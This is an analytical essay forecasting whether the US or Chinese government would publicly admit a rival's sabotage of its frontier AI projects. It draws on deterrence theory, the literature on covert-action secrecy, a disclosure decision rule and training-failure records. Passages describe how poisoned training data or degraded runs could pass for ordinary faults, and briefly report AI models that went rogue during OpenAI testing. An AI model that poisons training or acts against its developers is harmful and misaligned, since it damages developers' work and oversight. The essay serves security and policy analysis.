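# Would the United States or China Admit Sabotage of Its AI Effort?

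## Defining an admission of sabotage

Frontier AI development means building the most capable artificial intelligence models, and includes the data centres, chips, software and staff required. Companies in the United States and China lead it. Sabotage is a deliberate hostile act that damages, corrupts or delays a project. Since 2025 several strategists have argued that states will consider sabotaging a rival's AI projects, because they may come to see those projects as a threat to their own survival. If a state sabotaged a rival, the victim's government could tell its public about the attack, blame a faulty electrical transformer, or keep quiet. Forecasting which it would choose requires a rule for what counts as an admission.

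### What a saboteur could damage

A developer makes a frontier model mainly in a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which the model learns from data. The run produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Most training happens in a few very large buildings. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes work by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, who say a country needs accelerators (the specialised processors that do the computing), electricity, water, data sets and a skilled workforce for AI. They estimate that the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts of direct power. The OpenAI-Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts.

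An attacker can target any of these inputs. Bombing a building or cutting its power stops the machines at once. Corrupting the training data is harder to notice and may take little effort, because the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows, according to research cited by Help Net Security. A rival could also tamper with the supply of chips.

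Espionage, by contrast, copies information and leaves the original working. Public debate often confuses the two. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The agencies called the activity "aggressive, malicious", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, but the charge is copying, and the American models kept running. *China's Three-Front War on American AI* (Eastman, 2026), a partisan blog post, goes further and puts "sabotage" in its title, partly because of an alleged effort to stir up American worries about data centres. Covertly persuading people to oppose a building is influence, and it counts as sabotage only if the word covers everything a rival does that slows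 a project down.

China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence and counterintelligence agency, clearly distinguished data theft from physical damage in an October 2026 article about an attack on French supermarkets. Hackers had reached the refrigeration systems of hundreds of shops, switched on the defrost function and set the temperature to 50°C, which ruined the food. According to Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, the ministry warned that cyberattacks had moved beyond stealing data and could now damage physical systems.

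### Why strategists expect it: the MAIM argument

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, made the best-known case for expecting sabotage. They proposed that rival states could deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

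*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning, starting with superintelligence, or AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on that state's promises to hold back; in the paper's example, American assurances would not comfort Russia. Rivals also could not count on having time to catch up, because a developer that handed AI research over entirely to AI systems (an "intelligence recursion") might turn a lead of months into a permanent one. The developer might also lose control of the result, which would endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have a motive to stop the project before it finishes. They also have the means, because the data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground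 easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Each government knows that the other can do this, so each has a reason to hold back or negotiate.

The threat comes as a ladder. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises it as covert sabotage, then overt cyberattacks, then physical strikes, then wider hostilities against things that have nothing to do with AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes China as the attacker and sets out finer rungs:

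1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. unattributed physical sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
3. assassinations of leading researchers
4. conventional missile strikes
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. nuclear detonations at high altitude, which would destroy electronics across the country

He thinks each rung much less likely than the one before. He also gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reached superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down. The product is about 25% for the whole argument. Only the first two estimates matter for whether an attack takes place, and their product is 42%. These are one analyst's personal estimates, and they cover only Chinese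 attacks on American AI.

Critics mostly dispute that such threats would deter. MIRI argues that nobody can say what level of AI capability is forbidden, or see when a rival has reached it, because AI capabilities improve gradually and broadly. A state could approach that level without ever giving a clear pretext for an attack. Sabotage would also probably only delay a project, because developers monitor training closely and can restart from the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable and has a known sender, whereas a rival's AI progress is hard to observe and an attack using advanced AI could imitate another country's methods.

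Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fully automated research programme is a usable red line, and that deterrence has never required precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not require attribution, because an attack disrupts the project, and the fear of disruption deters, whether or not anyone can prove who did it.

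The reply is stronger on vagueness than on delay. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both kept building, only more slowly, though MIRI concedes that the sample is small. But a forecast about admissions depends on whether sabotage is plausible, not on whether MAIM keeps the peace, and the constant low-level interference that critics expect would produce more incidents to admit or conceal than a stable standoff would. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat early attacks as messages that a line has been crossed. Such a message only has to reach the rival's leaders, so a government could understand what had happened to it while its citizens had heard nothing. This is an inference from the theory, and it applies only to the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder, because a missile strike on Indiana could not be kept secret.

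### What governments had confirmed by November 2026

The news record up to November 2026 contains no public confirmation that a state has sabotaged frontier AI development in the United States or China. Attacks may still have gone undetected, or been detected and kept secret. If officials blamed a data-centre fire on an electrical fault, the record would look the same whether they had missed sabotage or concealed it.

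The closest cases come from wars elsewhere. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Six months later, according to Mint's *Decoded*, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the sites. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, the Russian internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centres. According to Mint, the Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with American-designed Nvidia chips, which makes them more like the targets of AI sabotage than the Amazon sites. But Russia is neither the United States nor China, and because it was openly at war, it had little choice about whether to call the damage an attack.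 The Gulf strikes hit an American company, but on foreign soil, and there is no sign that they targeted frontier training.

Other candidates do not meet the definition because they involve no hostile state or no alleged damage. *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (Satter, 2026) describes a breach at an AI company that OpenAI itself disclosed and traced to its own models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the MSS, named two American models as dangers to China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not claim anyone had used either model against China.

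### Five things a government can say

A government that discovers sabotage can respond at five levels of candour. It can keep silent. It can tell a cover story, which is a false, innocent explanation for visible damage. It can admit an incident but not an attack, for instance by confirming that a site has lost capacity without giving the cause. It can admit an attack without naming the attacker. Or it can make a full attribution, admitting the attack and naming the attacker.

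The second level is hard to recognise from outside, because a cover story and an honest account may use the same words. In November 2026, after failures at a National Security Agency network, in air traffic control and at several large companies, the Trump administration said that the outages were not part of a coordinated cyberattack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed them largely on a rush to patch and upgrade systems (AP, 2026). Nothing in that report shows the explanation to be false, but it would have been a cover story if the government had known of an attack.

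Full attribution has clear examples outside AI. French authorities accused Iran's Revolutionary Guard of the supermarket attacks, which caused physical damage. In October 2025, China's MSS accused the US National Security Agency by name over the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear*, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman describing that case as an attack combined with pre-positioning, which means gaining access to a system in peacetime to disrupt it later. Pre-positioning becomes sabotage only when someone uses the access to do harm.

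Whether a statement counts as an admission depends as much on who speaks as on what they say. The attacked firm may publish the facts, but its disclosure commits only the company. A regulator, intelligence agency, minister or national leader speaks for the state when making a public statement in an official capacity, and so does a justice department that unseals an indictment. An unnamed official does not, because the government can later disown the remark. In the same AP report, for example, an unnamed person said that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system, and it was not clear who was responsible. Judged by content alone, this would be an admitted attack with no attacker named, but it is a leak because the speaker was unnamed.

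### The question, and an invented case

The forecast question is whether the US or Chinese government, if it discovers that a hostile state has damaged a frontier AI project in its country, will say so publicly within 12 months.

The 12 months run from the day the government concludes that the damage was deliberate and hostile, which may come long after the damage. "Say so" means a public, on-the-record statement by the state that a deliberate hostile act damaged its country's AI development. The statement need not name the attacker or offer proof, but it must make clear that AI work suffered, so a general warning about foreign hackers does not count. Theft of model weights does not count either, because the victim still has a working model, though a commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that such theft arguably maims a project by narrowing its lead.

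Suppose the cooling pumps at an American data centre fail during a training run. Several thousand processors overheat, and the developer loses six weeks. On 10 April 2027 the FBI concludes that a foreign intelligence service had altered the software controlling the pumps, so the window closes on 10 April 2028.

| Response | What Washington says | Counts as yes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | Nothing, or "no comment" when a reporter asks | No |
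| Cover story | A worn valve caused the failure | No |
| Incident but not an attack | The site suffered damage and the cause is under investigation | No |
| Attack, attacker not named | Someone deliberately tampered with the cooling controls and halted AI training | Yes |
| Full attribution | A named foreign service tampered with them and halted AI training | Yes |

The most candid statement within the window determines the answer. If the Department of Energy blames the valve in May and the FBI director describes the tampering in December, the answer is yes, even if a newspaper forced the second statement by showing that the first was false. If the director waits until June 2028, the answer is no. It is also no if the developer announces the attack while every agency declines to comment, if an anonymous official confirms it to a reporter, or if Washington protests only in private to the attacker's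 ambassador. The same rules apply if the data centre is in China, where an MSS social media post describing sabotage of the training run would count as an admission but a local fire department's report of an electrical fault would not.

One case is a judgement call. The foreign service might have hired local criminals to wreck the pumps, as on the second rung of Delaney's ladder, and the government might announce their arrest while hiding who paid them. The government would then have admitted that the damage was deliberate. But if it knowingly passes the attack off as ordinary crime, it has concealed the foreign role, which is what the question is about, so it is better not to count this as an admission.

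An admission is easy to verify because it is public. Confirming that a government concealed an attack requires evidence that it knew and kept quiet, which has to come from a journalist, a researcher, the attacked firm, a rival state or a leaker. Any tally of known incidents will leave out the attacks that nobody exposed, and will therefore make governments look more forthcoming than they are.

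## Weighing a victim's reasons to speak or stay silent

A government that discovers sabotage can choose, for a while, whether to disclose it. Scholars have studied this choice mainly through cyberattacks and covert warfare, including stolen medical records, hacked politicians and Soviet pilots who fought secretly in the Korean War. None of their cases involves a sabotaged AI training run, so anything they imply about AI sabotage is an inference.

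### From silence to a named attacker

Gil Baram, a political scientist who earlier held cyber intelligence posts in Israel, describes four strategies open to an attacked state in *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?* (2021): full concealment, partial concealment, publicity without attribution, and publicity with attribution. Partial concealment includes both giving a cover story and admitting damage without mentioning the attack. Only the two publicity strategies would count as an admission in the forecast.

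A leader who fully conceals an attack avoids pressure to respond, denies the attacker any glory and spares the public alarm. The victim can also watch an intruder who believes nobody has noticed, learn its methods and feed it false information. This advantage matters less for sabotage than for spying, because someone who wrecks a cooling system can usually tell that the machines have stopped and that the victim must know. It matters more if the saboteur has slowly corrupted training data and cannot tell whether the developer has noticed.

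Governments turn to partial concealment when the damage is too visible to hide. *The Blame Game*, by Sommer and Baram, gives the example of an attack that cuts off a whole country's electricity, which the government can still call a technical failure. Baram's possible real case is the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. It was the fourth such incident in the western Pacific that year, and some experts suspected a cyberattack. The Navy and a US Cyber Command team found no evidence of one. The case is weak support for a cover-up, but it shows that an official denial may not end suspicion even when it is true.

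In July 2018, Singapore announced that intruders had stolen 1.5 million medical records, including the prime minister's, from the health care provider SingHealth, but it did not name the attacker. The head of its Cyber Security Agency called the attack deliberate and well planned, and said that operational security prevented him from revealing more. Baram and Sommer (2019), in *Strategic Decision-Making During Cyber Conflict*, suggest that Singapore may have withheld the name to protect intelligence sources and avoid a confrontation. They also suggest that it disclosed the theft because the thief might use the records to get at more of the citizens' data, and because the government would have looked worse if somebody else had broken the news. The fear of someone else breaking the news also applies to AI sabotage, but the concern for citizens' data hardly does, since a failed training run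 doesn't require citizens to protect their accounts.

In September 2021, shortly before a federal election, Germany accused Russian military intelligence of phishing attacks on its politicians. Baram points out that Germany could no longer conceal the campaign, because the security company FireEye had revealed it in April. Germany could still have left Russia unnamed, but by naming it, Germany won a supporting statement from the European Union and could present itself as able to trace its attackers.

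Attacks on nuclear programmes are more like AI sabotage, and their victims have admitted some facts while hiding others. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said in 2010, after Stuxnet, that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Syria acknowledged that Israeli aircraft had bombed a site in 2007, but described the reactor they destroyed as an unused military building. If Washington admitted a raid on a data centre but called the building a warehouse, that would still count as a no in the forecast.

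*A sliding scale of secrecy* (Baram, 2022) treats publicity as a matter of degree because of such mixtures. Baram uses a series of cyberattacks between Iran and Israel in 2020 and 2021 to argue that each point on the scale suits particular circumstances on both sides. A government's past choice is therefore a poor guide to its next one if the circumstances have changed.

### Rivals who keep the same secret

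During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American pilots while both governments hid it from their publics. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) quotes American intelligence memos from late 1951 and early 1952, which reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were in the war and that they were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. Later estimates of the total deployment range from 40,000 to 70,000. Washington could have exposed Moscow's role but kept it secret for about half a century.

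The political scientist Austin Carson built a theory on this puzzle. His *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) argues that adversaries in Korea used secrecy to keep the war limited, and his book *Secret Wars* (2018) extends the argument to other conflicts. In an E-International Relations interview, *Austin Carson*, he explains that both adversaries tacitly cooperated to conceal their clashes because they feared unwanted escalation.

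The reasoning assumes that neither side wants the clash to widen. If the public learns of it, hawks demand retaliation, and a leader who gives in puts the rival leader under the same pressure. Each leader also has to guess what the other intends. A rival that strikes in secret shows that it cares enough to act but would rather keep the fight small. A victim that detects the strike and keeps quiet sends a similar message. Carson calls this collusion, although the two sides need never discuss it. It can continue even after newspapers report an operation, because both governments still show restraint by refusing to confirm it. Carson calls such cases open secrets.

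The theory has a fair record on the kind of case it was meant to explain. According to the political scientist John Schuessler, a reviewer in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020), it correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions Carson examined. These were interventions in other people's wars, in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. The public already knew about the Korean War, so hiding that a Russian had shot down an American pilot there didn't require inventing an accident, whereas hiding the sabotage of a burnt-out data centre in Texas would.

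Schuessler doubts that Carson's theory extends to contests with very high stakes. He argues that governments could fight secretly in Korea or Afghanistan because they could tolerate losing there, and he expects no such restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Whether AI resembles Korea or Taiwan depends on how leaders see the stakes. If they accept the premise of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that the loser of the AI race may lose everything, the stakes are as high as over Taiwan. But one act of sabotage might delay a project by a few weeks, and a government can hide a setback of that size without conceding the race. Carson's theory therefore best fits attacks low on the escalation ladder, which do limited damage.

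Jessica Weeks, another of the reviewers, asks whether elected leaders can risk this kind of secrecy. Hawks may see a leader who hides a confrontation as weak, and voters may feel deceived if the secret gets out. She is writing about governments that intervene covertly, but a government that hides an attack on itself would face the same risks. Carson replies that few leaders would risk a regional or global war to protect their popularity. He adds that a president can quietly reassure hawks in Congress with a closed-door briefing on covert retaliation. Such a briefing would work only as long as Congress kept the secret.

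Winter-Levy mainly faults Carson for saying little about cyberspace or about how much more outsiders can now see. Commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators such as Bellingcat have made covert action harder to hide than it was in 1951. Carson himself argues that states are more likely to collude in keeping a secret when nobody else is exposing it. Moscow and Washington controlled most of what the world knew about the air war over Korea, but damage to an AI data centre would involve a private developer, its suppliers and probably an insurer.

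### What a government gains by speaking

Governments also have reasons to name their attackers. According to *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021), they may want to establish a rule of acceptable conduct, deter the attacker, force it to rebuild its tools, warn other potential victims, rally allies, or win credit and budget for the agency that solved the case. Deterrence looks like the weakest of these reasons. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which concluded that public disclosure made the groups pause but did not discourage later attacks.

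Four considerations then help or hinder a public accusation. The first is intelligence, which includes how sure the government is, what sources an accusation would reveal, and whether the government can stop others from publishing first. If the FBI had read a foreign service's messages to learn who tampered with an American cooling system, an accusation could end that access. Egloff and Smeets advise a government that cannot control the flow of information to take the initiative in public, because media pressure can quickly narrow its choices.

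The severity of the attack also matters. Every large state spies, so complaining about espionage does little to establish a rule against it. Denouncing destructive attacks does more, which should give a victim of sabotage more reason to speak. But Egloff and Smeets also advise governments to denounce only what they and their close allies would not do themselves. A government that wants to keep the option of sabotaging its rival's AI projects, as the deterrence proposal requires, has less to gain from calling such sabotage illegitimate. This inference could apply to Washington as well as Beijing.

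The government next considers its relations with the attacker and the timing of an accusation. In 2014 the United States unsealed an indictment of Chinese military hackers while officials were preparing a presidential summit, which pushed cybersecurity up the agenda. The same accusation during a delicate negotiation could wreck the talks. Finally, the government considers what it can do after an accusation. Going public makes it easier to win allied support or raise the matter at the United Nations, but it also invites a counter-response. Some attackers want to be named, because the accusation makes them look powerful.

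The Dutch handling of a Russian operation in 2018 shows how these considerations combine. On 13 April Dutch officers caught four members of Russian military intelligence in a car near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The hack had failed, so the severity was low. But the Dutch had seized the men's equipment and copied their passports, and could publish this evidence without revealing a secret source. Nothing leaked, so they could choose when to go public. They announced the case on 4 October, after months of diplomacy alongside the British and Americans, and within a day 17 other states and two international organisations had backed them. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents' *Attribution Tracker* describes unified statements by coalitions of states as "exceptionally rare".

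The Dutch waited nearly six months, almost half the forecast's 12-month window. A government that says nothing in the first months after an attack may be preparing its case.

Egloff and Smeets say their framework is an aid to decisions, not a model in which given conditions lead to a given response. It also deals mostly with accusing an attacker, while the forecast requires only that the victim admit the sabotage. An admission that names no country carries less risk for sources and for relations with the attacker.

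### A decision rule

Much of the decision depends on three quantities. Let *A* be the harm from admitting the attack, through embarrassment, lost sources and pressure to retaliate, minus whatever the government gains by speaking. Let *L* be the extra harm from getting caught hiding it. Let *p* be the chance that somebody exposes the attack, which depends on how visible the damage is and how many outsiders know about it.

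A government that admits the attack pays *A*. A government that hides it pays nothing if the secret holds. If the secret comes out, the public learns of the attack anyway, so the government pays *A* as well as the penalty *L*. The expected cost of hiding is therefore *p*(*A* + *L*), and admitting is better when

*A* < *p*(*A* + *L*), which means when *p* > *A*/(*A* + *L*).

The rearrangement assumes that *A* is positive. The two cases below use invented numbers, and in both, exposure does the government 10 units of harm in total.

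| Case | *A* | *L* | Admit if *p* is above | At *p* = 0.1 | At *p* = 0.4 | At *p* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admission hurts more than getting caught | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | Hide | Hide | Admit |
| Getting caught hurts more than admission | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | Hide | Admit | Admit |

At *p* = 0.4, hiding has an expected loss of 4 units in both cases. Admitting has a loss of 6 units in the first case and 2 in the second, so hiding is better in the first and admitting is better in the second. Two governments with the same chance of exposure can therefore make opposite choices without either making a mistake.

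Research on cyberattacks suggests some of what goes into *L*. Baram and Sommer think that hiding an incident can easily do the victim more harm than disclosing it at once. Paikowsky and Baram, in *Confess or Deny?*, argue that democracies which pass off attacks as technical malfunctions can lose public trust over time, with lasting harm to national security. Neither quantifies the loss, though other researchers have used survey experiments to measure how the public reacts to cyberattacks.

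When speaking would do a government more good than harm, *A* is negative and the government should admit the attack whatever the chance of exposure. Suppose an accusation would win sanctions and allied support worth 7 units but do 4 units of harm, so that *A* = −3, and suppose the penalty *L* is 2. Admitting leaves the government 3 units better off. Hiding leaves it no better off if the secret holds, and only 1 unit better off if the secret comes out, because the penalty is subtracted from the gain of 3. A government that wants a grievance against its rival may be in this position, and would then disclose even an attack it could conceal perfectly.

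*A* also depends on the form of the admission. If *A* is 6 for a statement that names the attacker but 3 for one that doesn't, the forecast depends on the lower value, because either statement would count as an admission. With *L* at 4, the threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.43.

Open secrets, by contrast, raise the threshold. The rule counts all of *A* against hiding whenever an attack comes to light, but if a newspaper reveals the sabotage and officials decline to comment, the pressure to retaliate may be weaker than after a presidential statement. If exposure brings only half of *A*, the expected loss from hiding in the table's first case is 7*p*, and the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. In the second case, it rises only from 0.2 to 0.22. Carson's argument therefore affects the threshold most where governments already have strong reasons to hide.

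The rule also treats a government as a single person with settled beliefs, but its agencies may disagree about whether to speak. If the government speaks, an intelligence agency bears any loss of a source, diplomats handle the quarrel with the attacker, and a law enforcement agency may want credit for a prosecution. Egloff and Smeets mention that one agency may be tracking an intruder that an allied agency is about to expose. Whether the government speaks may depend on which agency wins the argument, or on an official who speaks before it is over.

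The formula also doesn't allow for doubt about the cause. Engineers may think a pump failure was probably tampering but be unable to rule out a fault, and the formula omits the harm a government suffers if it wrongly accuses a rival. The forecast counts time only from when the government reaches a conclusion, but agencies can disagree about whether it has.

Escalation is the hardest factor to include, because *A* depends on how the attacker responds. A public accusation might lead to talks or to a second attack, and a small chance of war could outweigh every other item. A government may also delay the decision, since it can still speak later but cannot take back an accusation. The rule helps identify which facts would change a forecast, but it cannot supply the probability.

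### How often victims have spoken

Using cross-national data on offensive cyber operations between 1996 and 2019, *Public Secrets* (Baram 2023) finds that defenders adopted public strategies 50% of the time and perpetrators 20%. Defenders named the attacker at most 50% of the time, since a victim can go public without naming anyone. Democracies leaned towards naming attackers and claiming credit for their own operations, while less democratic states leaned towards public denial. Sommer and Baram had earlier planned to find out which circumstances lead a victim to speak by collecting a dataset of cyberattacks between states.

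The 50% figure is a poor base rate for AI sabotage because it averages over many countries and many kinds of operation. A government's openness about phishing emails is weak evidence of what it would do after losing a training run. The data also stop in 2019, before anybody had built an AI data centre on the scale of those in Texas and Indiana.

Every such count also omits attacks that victims hid and nobody exposed, so it overstates the share of victims who spoke. Larger datasets have the same gap. *Security through obfuscation*, by Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath, presents a dataset of 1,265 incidents from 2000 to 2019, all of them operations "which came to be known". EuRepoC, which draws on publicly available information, had recorded 1,643 incidents by April 2023. Chatham House's *Offensive cyber operations* (2023) quotes the scholar Lucas Kello's view that there is perhaps no other area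 of security in which "researchers know so little about so much activity".

Researchers can count only the attacks that become public, so they could greatly overstate how often governments admit being attacked. Suppose governments discover 100 attacks, admit 30 and hide 70, and outsiders later expose 30 of the hidden ones. Researchers then see 60 attacks, 30 of them admitted, and report an admission rate of 50% when the true rate is 30%. More generally, if the observed rate is 50% and outsiders expose a fraction *e* of the hidden attacks, the true rate is *e*/(1 + *e*). If outsiders expose one hidden attack in five, the true rate is about 17%. Nobody knows the real value of *e*, because calculating it would require counting the attacks that are still secret.

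The decision rule suggests that the missing cases are not a random sample. Governments have most reason to hide an attack when exposure is unlikely, so the attacks they hide are also the ones that outsiders are least likely to find. Paikowsky and Baram wrote that states so often avoid admitting attacks that real cases are rare, and they proposed to work partly with theoretical scenarios. Their claim is compatible with Baram's 50% if much of what states hide is missing from the data.

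Public records probably have larger gaps for authoritarian countries. In Goddard's roundtable, the political scientist Dan Reiter cites a quantitative study of terrorism which found that authoritarian states are better at keeping attacks on their soil secret. Researchers who overlook this may underestimate how much democracy reduces terrorism. If sabotage follows the same pattern, public records would miss more attacks in China than in the United States.

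An error in the opposite direction may arise when a dataset counts victims as silent even though they never detected the attack. The forecast concerns only governments that know of an attack, so including these cases makes such governments look more secretive than they are. These cases are hard to separate out. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) observes that when an attacker has privately revealed itself to a victim, outsiders cannot distinguish a government that does not know who attacked it from one that is pretending not to know. It is just as hard to tell whether a government knows that an attack took place at all. The 50% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for informed governments, but no available count shows by how much.

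## Judging whether outsiders would find out

A government that wants to hide sabotage has to estimate *p*, the chance that somebody else will reveal it. That chance depends largely on how the saboteur did the damage. A drone strike causes damage that neighbours can see and photograph, while altered training data does not. If the victim's own engineers never recognise the damage as deliberate, the government has nothing to admit or hide, and the forecast's 12-month window never starts.

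The table gives rough judgements for five kinds of attack. They are inferences from ordinary equipment failures and wartime strikes, because neither the United States nor China has confirmed a case of AI sabotage.

| Attack | Could the victim tell it from an accident? | What would an outsider see? | How soon? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted data or a degraded training run | Often not | A late or weak model | Months later, or never |
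| Cyberattack that destroys weights or disables a cluster | Usually, after an investigation | Nothing, unless the site also serves customers | Minutes for an outage; weeks or never for its cause |
| Sabotage of power or cooling | Probably, after inspecting the equipment | Smoke, a local power cut or an idle site | The same day if there is a fire; otherwise weeks |
| Insider or tampered hardware | Sometimes, and slowly | An arrest or a leak, if anything | Months or years |
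| Drone, missile or explosion | At once for a drone or missile; a lone explosion needs investigation | Fire and wreckage | Minutes or hours |

### Faults without a saboteur

Large training runs often break down. A run divides its work among thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing, and in the usual design all of them must work at once. When one fails, the job stops and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs that suffered 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At eight GPUs to a server, the usual number, that is about nine interruptions a day. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The paper estimates that with 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes.

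The best-known older figure for interruptions in AI training comes from Meta's Llama 3, whose training results the company published in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the run used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The largest clusters in use today are bigger than the one Meta used.

A saboteur could hide among these faults, but only by doing very little harm. Suppose a saboteur causes one extra crash a day in the 32,000-GPU job. If ordinary failures strike independently at a steady rate of about nine a day, the daily count varies by about three in either direction, the square root of nine. After *n* days the saboteur has added *n* crashes, while the ordinary total varies by about 3√*n*. The extra crashes reach twice that variation when *n* = 6√*n*, or after 36 days, so an operator who watched only the total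 would need about five weeks to become suspicious.

But Meta lost only 3–5% of its GPU time to about nine failures a day, so one more each day would waste just five to eight minutes, or three to five hours over the 36 days. To slow the job by a tenth, the saboteur would have to raise the failure rate to three or four times normal, and the operator would soon notice, even if it blamed a bad batch of chips. A saboteur who wants a worthwhile delay must either break something important or let the run continue and spoil the model.

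### Corrupted data and degraded runs

Computer errors sometimes spoil a model without any sabotage. In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong answer with no error message. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), these errors get past the error-correcting codes that normally catch hardware mistakes. Training can also become unstable because of the model's design, poor data or badly chosen settings. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) repeats two figures from before 2025. Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini.

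Meta's newer job gives a better idea of how long engineers take to find the cause. Numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of its 678 interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million, and the engineers traced those values back to the machine that had produced them.

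ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has had similar trouble. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, explain that when a calculation produces a meaningless value, the cause may be bad data, a programming error or a faulty chip. One faulty machine can also corrupt the whole model, because the machines pool their corrections to the weights at each step. By the time anyone notices the error, its origin is hard to find. The team once spent more than eight hours on stress tests before it identified the faulty machines.

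Both companies were looking for broken equipment, but if a saboteur had poisoned the training data, every machine would pass its tests. ByteDance's engineers sometimes respond to a sudden rise in a model's errors by skipping the problematic data or changing the settings. A team that did this with poisoned data might stop the errors without ever asking who had caused them. Applying these records to sabotage is an inference, but they suggest that a victim could easily mistake a careful attack for ordinary technical problems.

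Outsiders would know even less. They would see the model only after its release, and a model can disappoint for many innocent reasons. If the developer published the weights, researchers could test them for planted behaviour, but they would need the training records to show that a foreign service had planted it.

### Destroyed weights and disabled clusters

Engineers notice almost immediately when an intruder erases a model's weights or locks up the machines. They can usually rule out a hardware fault, because one fault seldom destroys every copy of a model. ByteDance, for instance, spreads its backups so that they are not all lost if one group of machines fails. A saboteur would have to find and delete the backups too, and would probably leave traces in the system's logs.

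A mistake by the company's own staff is a more plausible innocent explanation. Over three months, ByteDance recorded 9,582 cases of staff halting a job to change its code or data, about 17% of all incidents. Those figures cover 778,135 jobs of every size, so they are weak evidence about any single frontier run. But among ByteDance's large jobs, the engineers' own code caused 41 of the 62 memory-access errors in one month. Investigators might need days or weeks to establish that a destructive command came from an intruder and wasn't an employee's mistake.

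Outsiders are more likely to notice sabotage at a data centre that also serves customers. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that some data centres, including two of the Yandex sites, both train AI and host everyday cloud services. If an attack disables such a site, its customers complain within minutes. News of an attack on a cluster used only for training would have to come from an employee, a security firm hired to clean up, or the attacker. Even a public outage reveals only that something has stopped, so officials can blame a software fault.

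### Power and cooling

Cooling failures are rare enough in training records to attract attention. Salpekar and colleagues attribute only two of the 678 interruptions to cooling, against 155 to one type of memory. But their list covers only faults that stopped a training job, and a building's pumps and transformers also fail from ordinary wear. To tell sabotage from wear, the victim would have to open the equipment and read its control logs. The manufacturer, the electricity company and the insurer might all want to inspect it too, and with each inspection more people would know.

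Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a 2025 claim by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, that an attack of this kind costing $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The published version of Gladstone's report leaves out the method, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The long delay is plausible because many of the parts come mostly or only from China and have long waiting lists. Gladstone also expects China to slow deliveries of such parts if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. An American developer would find it hard to tell deliberate delays from those caused by high demand.

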